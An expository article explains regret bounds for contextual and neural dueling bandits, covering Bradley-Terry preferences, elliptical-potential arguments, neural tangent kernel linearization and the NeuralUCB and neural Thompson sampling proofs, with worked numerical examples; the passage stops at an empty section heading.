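# Regret bounds for neural dueling bandits and neural preference models under the neural tangent kernel

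## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options, called arms, and finds out only which of the two wins. The learner tries to lose as little as possible while working out which arm is best. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) traces the problem to Yue and Joachims, who posed it in 2009 for settings such as web search, where people find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to score either one. In 2015, Dudík and colleagues added a context to each round, such as a user's profile, so that the best arm can change from round to round.

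In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) use a neural network to estimate each arm's reward and prove an upper bound on the learner's cumulative regret. The proof follows an older one for linear rewards almost step by step. Reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers when developers train it on human feedback, also learn from pairwise comparisons, and Verma and colleagues present part of their theorem as a guarantee on the quality of these models.

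### The duel and the hidden score

At the start of a round the learner sees a context and K arms. A feature vector x describes each context-arm pair. The learner picks two of them, x₁ and x₂, and observes a single bit: which one won. Behind that bit the theory places a latent reward f(x), a score that nobody observes. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two:

P(x₁ beats x₂) = μ(f(x₁) − f(x₂)), with μ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

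If two arms have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning the duel. A reward gap of 1 gives the better arm a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

*Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) describes one way to derive the Bradley-Terry curve. Suppose the judge perceives each reward with independent random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the win probabilities are exactly those of Bradley-Terry. Gaussian errors give a slightly different curve, the Thurstone-Mosteller model. Both models assume a single ranking behind the choices, so arm A cannot tend to beat B, B tend to beat C, and C tend to beat A. Human preferences may well contain such cycles. Another branch of the dueling literature, which *Reinforcement Learning from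 Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) summarizes, allows cycles and therefore needs a different definition of the best arm.

To estimate f, the learner fits a function h by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the logistic loss

−Σ log μ(h(winner) − h(loser))

over all past duels. A duel whose winner h places 2 above the loser adds 0.13 to this sum. If h has the two the wrong way round by the same margin, the duel adds 2.13.

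The loss depends only on differences of h, and the probabilities depend only on differences of f, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing the learner can observe. The same is true of adding a different constant in each context, because the two arms of a duel share a context. Doubling every reward, however, would move the win rates away from one half. Differences are enough to pick the best arm in a context, but pairwise data alone cannot determine whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. The accuracy guarantee of Verma and colleagues covers f(x) − f(x'), not f(x) alone, because only differences can be learned from duels.

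### Two kinds of regret

Regret is the reward the learner gives up by not always choosing the best arm, x⋆. Because the learner chooses two arms per round, x₁ and x₂, there are two natural ways to measure it. Average regret compares the best arm with the mean of the pair, f(x⋆) − (f(x₁) + f(x₂))/2. Weak regret compares it with the better member of the pair, f(x⋆) − max{f(x₁), f(x₂)}. If arms A, B and C have rewards 1.0, 0.6 and 0, choosing B and C gives an average regret of 0.7 and a weak regret of 0.4.

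| Duel | Chance that the first arm wins | Average regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| A against B | 60% | 0.2 | 0 |
| A against C | 73% | 0.5 | 0 |
| B against C | 65% | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Weak regret suits a user who takes the better option and ignores the other. Average regret counts both options and is zero only when the learner duels the best arm against itself (or against an exact tie), which gives it no information. To keep average regret low, the learner therefore has to stop experimenting in most rounds.

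Weak regret never exceeds average regret, so an upper bound on average regret also applies to weak regret. Bengs and colleagues proved that with linear rewards in d features, weak regret over T rounds must grow at least as fast as √(dT) on some problems. This is the same order as the known limit for average regret, so targeting weak regret does not allow a much better bound in the worst case. Most papers work with average regret, including *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026).

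A regret bound is sublinear if the bound divided by the number of rounds, T, tends to zero. For example, if the regret in each round is at most 1, a theorem might bound the total regret by 20√T. After 100 rounds this bound is 200, which is worse than the trivial limit of 100. It improves on the trivial limit only after 400 rounds. The bound allows an average regret of 0.2 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.02 after a million. A sublinear bound therefore describes long-run performance, and its constants affect how many rounds are needed before it is informative.

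Sublinear regret also constrains only the average regret per round, which must go to zero. Verma and colleagues write that a policy with sublinear regret will eventually find the best arm and recommend only that one, which is slightly stronger than the definition implies. For example, a policy that plays a bad pair in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best arm otherwise, has regret of order √T, but its mistakes only become rarer and never stop.

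### The linear case

Suppose now that f(x) = θᵀx, where x holds d known features and θ is an unknown vector of weights. The outcome of a duel then depends only on the difference z = x₁ − x₂, and the first arm wins with probability μ(θᵀz). Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (later papers cite this work as Saha 2021), used this to turn the duel into a logistic regression on differences. The design matrix records what the learner has tried so far:

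V = λI + Σ zzᵀ.

The sum runs over past duels and λ > 0 is the regularization strength. From V comes the central quantity of the whole theory, the uncertainty of a pair, which is the length of x − x' measured in the inverse of V:

w(x, x') = ‖x − x'‖ in V⁻¹ = √((x − x')ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x')).

It is small if past duels have covered the direction x − x', and large if they have not.

For example, we can give arms A, B and C from the table the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). With θ = (1.0, 0.6), their rewards are the same as before. If λ = 1, V starts as the identity matrix. A duel between A and C has the feature difference (1, 0), which changes V to a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1.

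| Pair | Uncertainty before any duel | After one duel of A and C | After nine duels of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.05 |

The duels reduce uncertainty only along the first feature. After nine of them, the uncertainty about B against C is unchanged, and the uncertainty about A against B, the comparison that decides which arm is best, has barely fallen. If the learner had started with A against B, the most uncertain pair, a single duel would have brought all three uncertainties to 0.82.

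What makes w useful is a theorem about the estimated weights θ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ lies within the confidence ellipsoid

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ β²

in every round at once. The ellipsoid is thin in directions with many duels and long in directions with few. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives, for any pair, an error of at most β·w(x, x') in the estimated reward difference. The proof is delicate because the learner chooses each duel in light of earlier outcomes, so the data are not independent samples. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, dealt with this by means of a new inequality for martingales, and they mention several earlier papers that had overlooked the problem. For rewards that the learner observes directly, with noise of size R and weights of length at most S, their radius is

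β = R√(2 log(√(det V / det λI)/δ)) + √λ·S.

For duels, Saha and Gopalan get a radius of order √(d log T)/κ_μ, where κ_μ is the smallest slope of the link function μ over the reward gaps that can occur. The radius is larger when κ_μ is small because win rates hardly change with reward where μ is nearly flat.

Bounding regret by uncertainty depends on how the learner picks its pairs. Saha and Gopalan's first algorithm, MaxInP, keeps every arm that could still be the best given the ellipsoid, and duels the two of these with the largest w. Let x be either arm in the chosen pair (x₁, x₂). Since x is still a candidate, its estimated reward is at most β·w(x⋆, x) below that of the best arm, x⋆. The error in this estimated gap is also at most β·w(x⋆, x), so the true gap is at most 2β·w(x⋆, x). Since x⋆ is a candidate too and the learner chose the most uncertain pair, w(x⋆, x) is at most w(x₁, x₂).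 Regret in the round is therefore at most 2β·w(x₁, x₂).

It remains to add up these uncertainties over T rounds, and here the elliptical potential argument comes in. Each duel multiplies the determinant of V by exactly 1 + w², where w is the pair's uncertainty just before the duel. Taking logarithms,

log det V − log det λI = Σ log(1 + w²).

A large enough λ keeps w at most 1, and then w² is at most 2 log(1 + w²). The squared uncertainties therefore sum to at most twice the growth of the log-determinant. In the example, the nine duels of A and C have squared uncertainties 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/9, which add up to 2.83. The determinant grows from 1 to 10, so the bound is 2 log 10, or 4.61. A tenth duel of A and C would add only 0.10 to the log-determinant, because little uncertainty about that pair remains, while a first duel of B and C would add 0.69.

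The budget itself is small. If no difference is longer than L, the log-determinant grows by at most d log(1 + TL²/(λd)), which is proportional to the number of features but only logarithmic in the number of rounds. A second use of Cauchy-Schwarz turns the sum of squares into a plain sum:

Σ w ≤ √(T·Σ w²) ≤ √(2Td log(1 + TL²/(λd))).

*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) shows that this argument is tight even with a single feature, so the logarithm does not come from a loose calculation.

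Multiplying by 2β gives total regret of order d√T/κ_μ, up to logarithms. One factor of √d comes from the radius of the ellipsoid and the other from the sum of uncertainties. Saha and Gopalan also proved that no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than √(dT), and gave a second, staged algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. CoLSTIM, the algorithm of Bengs and colleagues, uses randomly perturbed estimates to pick a leader, then picks the challenger with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the leader. Its regret is also of order d√T, and improves to order √(dT) if the smallest eigenvalue of V grows fast enough, that is, if the duels cover all directions.

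Algorithms with equal guarantees can perform differently. In simulations with 50 arms and 10 features, Bengs and colleagues found that MaxInP did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random and much worse than CoLSTIM. In their own simulations with the same numbers of arms and features, Saha and Gopalan found that MaxInP outperformed every earlier method they tried. Bengs and colleagues had to guess MaxInP's tuning constants, which may account for part of the disagreement.

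### When the reward is not linear

All of this assumes that f is linear in features chosen by hand in advance. A linear function on a line segment always has a maximum at one of the ends, so if the best arm is between them, a linear estimate can't rank it strictly first, however much data is collected.

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, proved a general version of this for rewards that the learner observes directly. Any algorithm with the optimal d√T regret on linear problems has regret proportional to T on some problem in which just one arm departs from linearity. Their proof starts from a linear problem with about √T arms. To keep its regret near √T, the algorithm must try some bad arm only a few times. If that arm's reward is then raised until it is the best, the algorithm still rarely tries it and loses a constant amount in most rounds. The theorem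 also applies to a neural algorithm that is optimal on linear problems, so it shows the risk of assuming any structure that may be wrong more than it supports using networks.

A linear learner can still do well on some nonlinear rewards. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) cites known regret bounds of order d√T + ε√d·T for rewards that stay within ε of a linear function. When ε is small, the second term may not matter until T is large. Even a poor linear fit can be good enough if it peaks at the best arm.

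Verma and colleagues tested the dueling case on two synthetic rewards, 10(xᵀθ)² and cos(3xᵀθ), with five features and five arms. The linear algorithms, including CoLSTIM, had linear regret, and the neural ones did better. These rewards are close to a worst case for linear models because both functions take the same value at x and −x and the feature distribution is symmetric around zero, so the best linear fit is flat. The experiment shows that linear algorithms can fail on simple, smooth functions, but not how often they would fail on real preferences.

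A neural network can represent such rewards, but the linear proof does not obviously apply to it. The proof needs features that stay fixed from the first duel on, and a network's features change as it trains. A network may also have many more weights than there are duels, and if d were the number of weights, d√T would exceed the trivial limit. The neural bounds are meant to get around both obstacles by using tangent features, which are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights at initialization, and by counting only the directions that the data explore.

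## The neural tangent kernel and lazy training

A network can supply fixed features if it behaves like its own first-order approximation. Around the initial weights θ0, a Taylor expansion gives

h(x;θ) ≈ h(x;θ0) + ⟨g(x;θ0), θ − θ0⟩,

where g(x;θ0) is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. The right-hand side is linear in θ, though not in x. Since g(x;θ0) depends only on the input and the random starting weights, training never alters it. Dividing it by √m, where m is the width (the number of units in each hidden layer), keeps its length roughly independent of the width. The result is the vector of tangent features of x.

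### The kernel and how to compute it

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two inputs' tangent features in the limit of infinite width. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in this limit the inner product converges to a fixed function K(x, x') that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, not on their random draw. They also proved that K stays constant during training. As *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains, this replaces a highly non-convex training problem with a convex one.

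The kernel determines how much training on one input changes the network's estimate at another. If the learner takes a small gradient step on the outcome of one duel, h(x) changes in proportion to K(x, winner) − K(x, loser). The estimate rises for inputs that the kernel rates as more similar to the winner than to the loser, and the change is larger if the network had predicted that the other arm would win.

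For networks with the activation σ(z) = max(z, 0), known as ReLU, Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, give the kernel as a recursion over layers. It starts from Σ₁ = H̃₁ = ⟨x, x'⟩ and continues with

Σₗ₊₁ = 2·E[σ(u)σ(v)],

H̃ₗ₊₁ = 2·H̃ₗ·P(u > 0 and v > 0) + Σₗ₊₁.

Here u and v are the signals that a random unit receives from x and x'. They are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and with variances and covariance given by Σₗ. The first line measures how similar the two inputs are after one more random layer. The second line adds up the inner products of the gradients layer by layer. A weight below a unit affects the output only when that unit is active, so the lower layers contribute through units that are active on both inputs. With L layers of weights, the kernel is (H̃_L + Σ_L)/2, which counts the output layer in full and the lower layers at half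 weight. H is the matrix of kernel values over all contexts and arms.

For a two-layer network and inputs of length 1, the kernel depends only on the angle between the inputs. It is 1.5 for identical inputs, 0.78 at 60 degrees, 0.32 at a right angle and 0 for opposite inputs.

### Why each weight moves less in a wider network

A small network shows where the constancy comes from. The following one is a ReLU version of an example by Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*:

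h(x;θ) = (1/√m) Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢx).

The input x is a single number, the weights wᵢ start as standard normal draws, and the signs vᵢ are random and stay fixed. At the start, the m terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is of order √m and the output is of order 1. Training can move each active weight in the direction that raises the output, so these changes add up. At x = 1, about half the units are active, and raising the output by 1 requires moving each active weight by only 2/√m.

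| Width m | Movement of each active weight | Length of the whole movement | Units that switch off | Actual rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.41 | 4% | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.4% | 0.996 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1.41 | 0.04% | 0.9996 |

The linear approximation predicts a rise of exactly 1. The actual rise, averaged here over initial draws, is smaller because some units' weights cross zero during training, and those units drop out of the gradient. Fewer units cross when the steps are smaller.

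Neural bandit papers instead start the weights at a size of about 1/√m and multiply the output by √m. Each weight then moves by about 1/m during training, and the weight vector as a whole moves by about 1/√m. This is why their theorems contain √m‖θ − θ0‖, which stays of order 1.

### Small movement, steady gradients and accurate linearization

Liu and colleagues argue that wide networks are linear because their curvature shrinks with width, not because their weights hardly move. Each weight moves little, but the total movement does not shrink, as the third column of the table shows, because the output has to change by a fixed amount and the gradient has bounded length. With a smooth activation in place of ReLU, the matrix of second derivatives in the example is diagonal, with entries of order 1/√m. The gradient can change by at most the curvature times the distance travelled, so over a fixed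 distance it becomes constant as m grows.

If we put a logistic function on top of the same network, the gradient can change much more even though the weights move exactly as before. By the chain rule, the new gradient is the old one times the slope of the logistic function. This slope is 0.25 at an output of 0 and 0.045 at an output of 3, so moving from 0 to 3 shrinks the gradient by a factor of 5.5, however wide the network is. Liu and colleagues trained networks of up to a million units on a small synthetic dataset and found that the kernel became nearly constant as the width grew when the output was linear, but always changed substantially when the output was a softmax. A single narrow layer inside an otherwise wide network also prevented the kernel from becoming nearly constant.

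The Bradley-Terry model for duels passes reward differences through the logistic function, so the probability of winning is not linear in the weights, even at infinite width. The theory linearizes only the reward h and treats the logistic function separately, through the link slope κ_μ.

A linear approximation can also be accurate when the gradient changes substantially. The function w + 0.01·cos(100w) stays within 0.02 of its linear approximation at w = 0, yet its slope varies between 0 and 2. By contrast, the gradient of a model that is linear in its weights stays constant however far the weights move. A regret proof for neural bandits has to control both the gradient and the linearization error, because the gradient determines the uncertainty of each arm and the linearization error affects the estimated reward.

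ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the curvature argument does not apply directly in the bandit proofs. Zhou and colleagues first show that the trained weights after t rounds lie within 2√(t/(mλ)) of θ0, where λ is the regularization strength. They then use earlier results on ReLU networks to show that, over such a distance, both the relative change in the gradient and the linearization error fall as m^(−1/6), up to logarithms and factors that grow with t. This is much slower than the 1/√m rate in the example.

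### Lazy training by scaling the output

Width is only one way to get this behavior. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the term lazy training for any case in which the model stays close to its linearization until training stops. They proved that almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is scaled by a large constant α.

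We can see this in a model with a single weight, h(w) = w² − 1. Start at w = 1 and train αh to reach a target of 1.

| Scale α | Final weight | Change in gradient | Linear approximation of the final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 41% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.049 | 4.9% | 0.976 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 0.5% | 0.998 |

With a larger multiplier, the weight doesn't have to move as far, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues use a single ratio to judge whether training is lazy. The ratio is the initial error times the size of the second derivative, divided by the squared size of the first derivative. Training is lazy when this ratio is far below 1. In the example, it is 0.5/α.

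Liu and colleagues object that multiplying the output is equivalent to shrinking the targets toward zero, which nobody does in practice, and that ordinary wide networks satisfy the criterion through low curvature instead. Chizat and colleagues treat two-layer networks separately, so the two groups disagree more about what to call the effect than about the mathematics. In both accounts, the scale of the output layer is decisive. If the small network above had a factor of 1/m instead of 1/√m, each active weight would have to move by 2 to raise the output by 1, at any width, so the network's gradients would never become constant.

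Lazy training can reduce a network's accuracy. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime, while a ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. Some older methods with fixed features reach 82% to 84%. The lazy networks' training accuracies were also low, at 61% and 55%. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which slows gradient descent, and cite another linearized network, designed to avoid the problem, that reached 77.4%. The gap between lazy and ordinary training therefore overstates the accuracy lost by using tangent features.

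### Wide networks that still learn features

An infinitely wide network need not be lazy. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) studied a family of parametrizations, which are rules for how the initial weights, the multipliers in each layer and the learning rate scale with width. They asked whether the activations of the last hidden layer (the "features") change during training as the width tends to infinity.

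In a network with one hidden layer of m units, how much a training step changes each unit's activation depends on the output weights, because the gradient reaches a unit through its output weight. Under the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used, this weight has an effective size of 1/√m, so a training step changes the activation by about 1/√m. This change vanishes as m grows, but the network's output still moves because m such changes add up. Under the mean-field scaling, the output weights have size 1/m but the learning rate is m times larger, so each activation changes by an amount that does not shrink as m grows.

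Yang and Hu considered the parametrizations in their family that neither diverge nor stay unchanged during training, and proved that each one either learns features at infinite width or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU, trained by stochastic gradient descent for a number of steps that does not grow with width. PyTorch's default parametrization follows a fixed kernel once the learning rate is small enough to be stable. Yang and Hu propose a modification, the maximal update parametrization, which starts the output weights smaller and lets the hidden layers take larger steps, so that the network learns features at any width.

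*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) proves a similar dichotomy for adaptive optimizers such as Adam, in which a nonlinear counterpart replaces the kernel regime. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) studies a parametrization in which the signals beyond the first layer vanish at initialization, and shows that networks parametrized this way can still learn features in every layer after the first gradient step.

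Training does not change a network's features in the kernel limit, so pretraining gives the network nothing it could carry over to a new task. Yang and Hu tested this with word embeddings. The embeddings of American cities and states stayed essentially random in the kernel limit, while networks that learned features separated the two groups. They call this a "fatal weakness" of the theory as a model of practical networks. It is the limit's most awkward consequence for reward models, which usually start from a pretrained language model and depend on that transfer to be useful.

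This does not settle how a reward model behaves during fine-tuning. Finite networks in the default parametrization do learn features, as Yang and Hu point out. A network may also learn its features in pretraining and then change little while it learns from preferences. A linear approximation around the pretrained weights could then be accurate, but its kernel would be computed at those weights, whereas the recursion describes the kernel of a random network. Only measurements on language models can show whether fine-tuning changes the network this little.

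### Starting from an output of zero

The Taylor expansion includes the initial output h(x;θ0), a term that the linear theory lacks. In an ordinary random network, this output is of order 1 and varies with the input, so the learner would begin with arbitrary preferences. Zhou and colleagues remove it by building the network from two halves whose initial outputs cancel. Each hidden layer's weight matrix has the same random block W twice on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the output weights are w for the first half and −w for the second.

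The halves cancel only if they receive the same input, so the construction replaces each context x of length 1 with the doubled vector (x, x)/√2, which preserves all lengths and inner products. If each half computes 0.7 at the start, the output is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. The gradients do not cancel, because the output increases with the first half's value and decreases with the second's. Training can move the halves to, say, 0.9 and 0.5, for an output of 0.4.

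Chizat and colleagues get the same zero initial output without doubling the input, by duplicating the hidden units and flipping the signs of the copies' output weights. For their image classifiers, they subtracted the initial output instead. Zero initial output does not by itself make a network lazy, since Yang and Hu proved that every parametrization in their family that learns features also has it at infinite width.

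### Writing any reward as a linear function

With the initial output gone, the remaining question is whether the latent reward f is linear in the tangent features. Zhou and colleagues answer it with a lemma on which the neural bandit proofs rest. Suppose that every eigenvalue of H is at least λ0 > 0, and that the network is wide enough. Then, with high probability over the initial weights, there is a weight vector θ_f such that

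f(x) = ⟨g(x;θ0), θ_f − θ0⟩

for every one of the TK context-arm pairs that appear in T rounds with K arms. Its distance from the start satisfies

√m‖θ_f − θ0‖ ≤ √(2**f**ᵀH⁻¹**f**) ≤ B,

where **f** is the vector of the TK rewards and B is the norm bound, a number that the theorem takes as given. If we treat √m(θ_f − θ0) as the unknown weights and the tangent features as the known features, this is the linear model of the previous section, and B bounds the length of the weight vector.

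For the proof, let G be the matrix whose columns are the tangent features of all TK pairs, so that GᵀG is the finite-width version of H. If the network is wide enough, the two are within λ0/2 of each other, so GᵀG is at least H/2 and therefore invertible. The columns of G are then linearly independent, so the TK linear equations for θ_f have an exact solution. The shortest solution has squared length **f**ᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹**f**, which is at most 2**f**ᵀH⁻¹**f**.

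This is interpolation of finitely many points. For example, 1,000 rounds with 5 arms give 5,000 equations, while a two-layer network with 20 inputs and 1,000 hidden units has 21,000 weights (the proof requires a far larger width). The argument would hold even if each reward had been chosen at random. The learner never computes θ_f, which depends on the true rewards, and the lemma does not apply to inputs outside the list.

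The eigenvalue condition fails if the same context-arm pair appears in two rounds, because H then has two identical rows and its smallest eigenvalue is zero. A fixed set of arms without changing contexts therefore violates the condition in the second round. Zhou and colleagues call the condition mild because it holds as long as no two contexts are parallel. The lemma is easy to repair for repeated pairs by listing each pair once, since f gives both copies the same reward. Pairs that are very similar but not identical cause a different problem, because they make λ0 tiny.

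### What the norm bound assumes

Zhou and colleagues write that they assume only that the reward function is bounded. This is accurate for the lemma, but B also appears in the regret bound, and its size depends on how well the reward agrees with the kernel. The table gives the smallest B that the lemma allows for two contexts whose kernel value is 1 with themselves and ρ with each other.

| Kernel value ρ | Rewards 1 and 1 | Rewards 1 and −1 |
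|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 2.83 |
| 0.99 | 1.42 | 20 |

Fitting opposite rewards for similar contexts requires a larger change in the weights than fitting equal rewards, because the contexts' tangent features differ only slightly. If we know only that rewards lie between −1 and 1, the best general guarantee from the eigenvalue condition is B ≤ √(2TK/λ0), which grows with the number of rounds and can make the regret bound useless.

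Keeping B bounded requires an assumption about f, usually that f belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that the kernel can represent with a finite norm. Zhou and colleagues show that √(**f**ᵀH⁻¹**f**) never exceeds the norm of f in this space, however many contexts arrive. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines B from the observed contexts in nearly the same way and notes the same relation. *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2022) explicitly assumes that f lies in this space and has norm at most B.

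For inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, the assumption is a smoothness condition. Kassraie and Krause split f into components of increasing frequency k, divide the squared size of each component by an eigenvalue of order k^(−d), and require the sum of these ratios to be finite. They point out that this is less restrictive than the condition for many standard kernels, whose eigenvalues shrink faster. But f must still have roughly d/2 derivatives, so the condition becomes stricter as the number of input features grows. Two answers that differ only in the word "not" may deserve very different rewards, and if their feature vectors are almost the same, a reward function that separates them needs a large B.

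## Confidence bounds from network gradients: NeuralUCB and neural Thompson sampling

When the reward is linear in the tangent features, a learner can use them like the hand-picked features of a linear bandit and measure its uncertainty in the same way. Zhou and colleagues built NeuralUCB on this idea, and Zhang and colleagues followed with neural Thompson sampling (NeuralTS). The neural dueling algorithms are based on these two. In NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, the learner plays one arm per round and observes a number instead of the winner of a duel. This number is f(x), which lies between −1 and 1, plus noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R.

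### One round of NeuralUCB

UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The learner scores each arm by the highest reward that is still plausible for it, so an arm can score well because its estimate is high or because little is known about it. At the start of a round, the learner has weights θ, trained on the earlier rewards, and a design matrix V, which began as λI. It then does the following:

1. For each arm x, compute the network's estimate h(x;θ) and the gradient g(x;θ).
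2. Compute the uncertainty w(x) = √(g(x;θ)ᵀ V⁻¹ g(x;θ)/m) and the score h(x;θ) + β·w(x). The second term is the exploration bonus.
3. Play the arm with the highest score, observe its reward, and add g(x;θ)g(x;θ)ᵀ/m to V.
4. Reset the weights to θ0 and run J steps of gradient descent on the loss

½ Σ (h(xᵢ;θ) − rᵢ)² + ½ mλ‖θ − θ0‖²,

where the sum runs over all past rounds and rᵢ is the reward observed in round i. The penalty equals ½λ times the squared length of √m(θ − θ0), so it is ordinary ridge regularization for the linear model in tangent features. It pulls the weights back to their random starting point, whereas the usual weight decay pulls them toward zero.

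The main part of the multiplier β is the radius that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derived for linear rewards, with B as the bound on the weights:

β = R√(log(det V/det λI) + 2 log(1/δ)) + √λ·B.

NeuralUCB adds corrections for finite width and unfinished training. The learner can compute the determinant from its own data, but B depends on the unknown rewards and must be supplied separately. Zhou and colleagues used a tuned constant in place of β in their experiments.

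### A bonus worked out

A real network has one tangent feature per weight, but two features are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that λ = 1 and β = 1, and that the learner has played arm A four times, with rewards that add up to 3. Arm A has the tangent features (1, 0), so V is diagonal with entries 5 and 1. The ridge estimate puts a weight of 3/5 = 0.6 on the first feature and nothing on the second. For arm B, with features (0.8, 0.6), the estimate is 0.48 and the uncertainty is

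w(B) = √(0.8²/5 + 0.6²/1) = √0.488 = 0.70.

| Arm | Tangent features | Estimate + bonus | After playing B and observing 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 | 0.60 + 0.43 = 1.03 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 + 0.70 = 1.18 | 0.49 + 0.57 = 1.06 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 + 1 = 1.00 | 0.01 + 0.87 = 0.88 |

Arm A has the best estimate, but the learner plays B, mostly because it has no data on the second feature. The reward of 0.5 is close to B's estimate, so the estimates hardly change, but the bonuses shrink. C's bonus shrinks even though the learner has never played C, because C shares the second feature with B.

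### Sampling instead of adding a bonus

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. NeuralTS approximates this by drawing a reward for each arm from a normal distribution with mean h(x;θ) and variance ν²σ², where σ² = λ·w(x)², and playing the arm with the highest draw. It uses the same loss and design matrix V as NeuralUCB, but it retrains the network before adding the played arm's gradient to V, so that gradient is computed at the new parameters.

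In the example, with ν = 1, the standard deviations equal the bonuses in the third column. NeuralUCB would always play B, while NeuralTS would play A about 43% of the time, B 36% and C 21%.

NeuralTS draws only one number per arm, which takes much less computation than drawing a whole set of network weights, as many earlier neural versions of Thompson sampling do. However, the draws are independent, so two nearly identical arms can get very different numbers. NeuralUCB and NeuralTS both compute uncertainty from the gradients of every layer, whereas methods such as *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) save computation by exploring with the last layer only.

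Randomness helps if rewards arrive late. Until the next update, NeuralUCB makes the same choice every time it sees the same context, while NeuralTS keeps trying different arms. When Zhang and colleagues delivered rewards in batches, the regret of NeuralTS rose much less than that of NeuralUCB.

### How the proof bounds the regret of one round

The proof for NeuralUCB starts from the lemma that the true reward is linear in the tangent features at initialization, with weights θ_f. The lemma requires a wide network and a neural tangent kernel matrix whose smallest eigenvalue λ0 is positive.

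The next step is to show that the trained weights are close to θ_f in the directions that the data cover. Zhou and colleagues first consider a simpler learner that fits a ridge regression to the initial tangent features and never trains the network. These features are fixed and the reward is linear in them, so the theorem for linear bandits applies. Under the noise condition and the norm bound B, the theorem places θ_f in an ellipsoid around the ridge estimate, with the radius β given above.

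The trained network must then end up near the ridge estimate. At θ0 the network outputs zero, so if no observed reward exceeds 1 in size, the loss after t rounds starts at t/2 or less. Gradient descent on the linearized loss never increases it, so the penalty also stays below t/2, and the weights stay within √(t/(mλ)) of θ0. Over such a short distance the gradients of a wide network hardly change, and the real weights follow almost the same path as the linearized ones. (The bound of 1 applies to rewards with their noise included, which is slightly more than the stated noise condition guarantees.)

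The penalty also makes the linearized loss strongly convex, so gradient descent converges at a known rate. For a network with L layers of weights, it needs on the order of TL/λ steps, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of width. With 10,000 rounds, two layers and λ = 1, that is on the order of 20,000 steps per round, times a logarithmic factor.

Together these steps give an ellipsoid around the trained weights:

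(θ_f − θ)ᵀ V (θ_f − θ) ≤ β²/m.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this into an error of at most β·w(x) in the estimated reward of any arm, plus a linearization error ε. This uses the width again, together with the zero initial output. If x is the arm played and x⋆ the best arm, then

f(x⋆) ≤ h(x⋆;θ) + β·w(x⋆) + ε ≤ h(x;θ) + β·w(x) + ε ≤ f(x) + 2β·w(x) + 2ε.

The middle inequality holds because x had the highest score. The regret of the round is therefore at most 2β·w(x) + 2ε. This bound does not depend on the uncertainty about the best arm, so the learner can incur large regret only by playing an arm that is still uncertain, and playing that arm reduces its uncertainty.

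NeuralTS has no such middle inequality, because the best arm's draw may be low. The proof requires ν to be large enough for an arm's draw to exceed its true reward, up to ε, with probability at least 1/(4e√π), or about 5%. Zhang and colleagues call an arm saturated if it falls short of the best arm by more than a certain multiple of its own uncertainty. When the best arm's draw is high enough, it almost always beats the draws of all saturated arms. The learner therefore regularly plays an unsaturated arm, which is either nearly optimal or still uncertain. This bounds the expected regret of a round by a multiple of the expected uncertainty of the arm played. A further concentration inequality extends the bound from expected regret to actual regret.

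### Why the number of weights drops out

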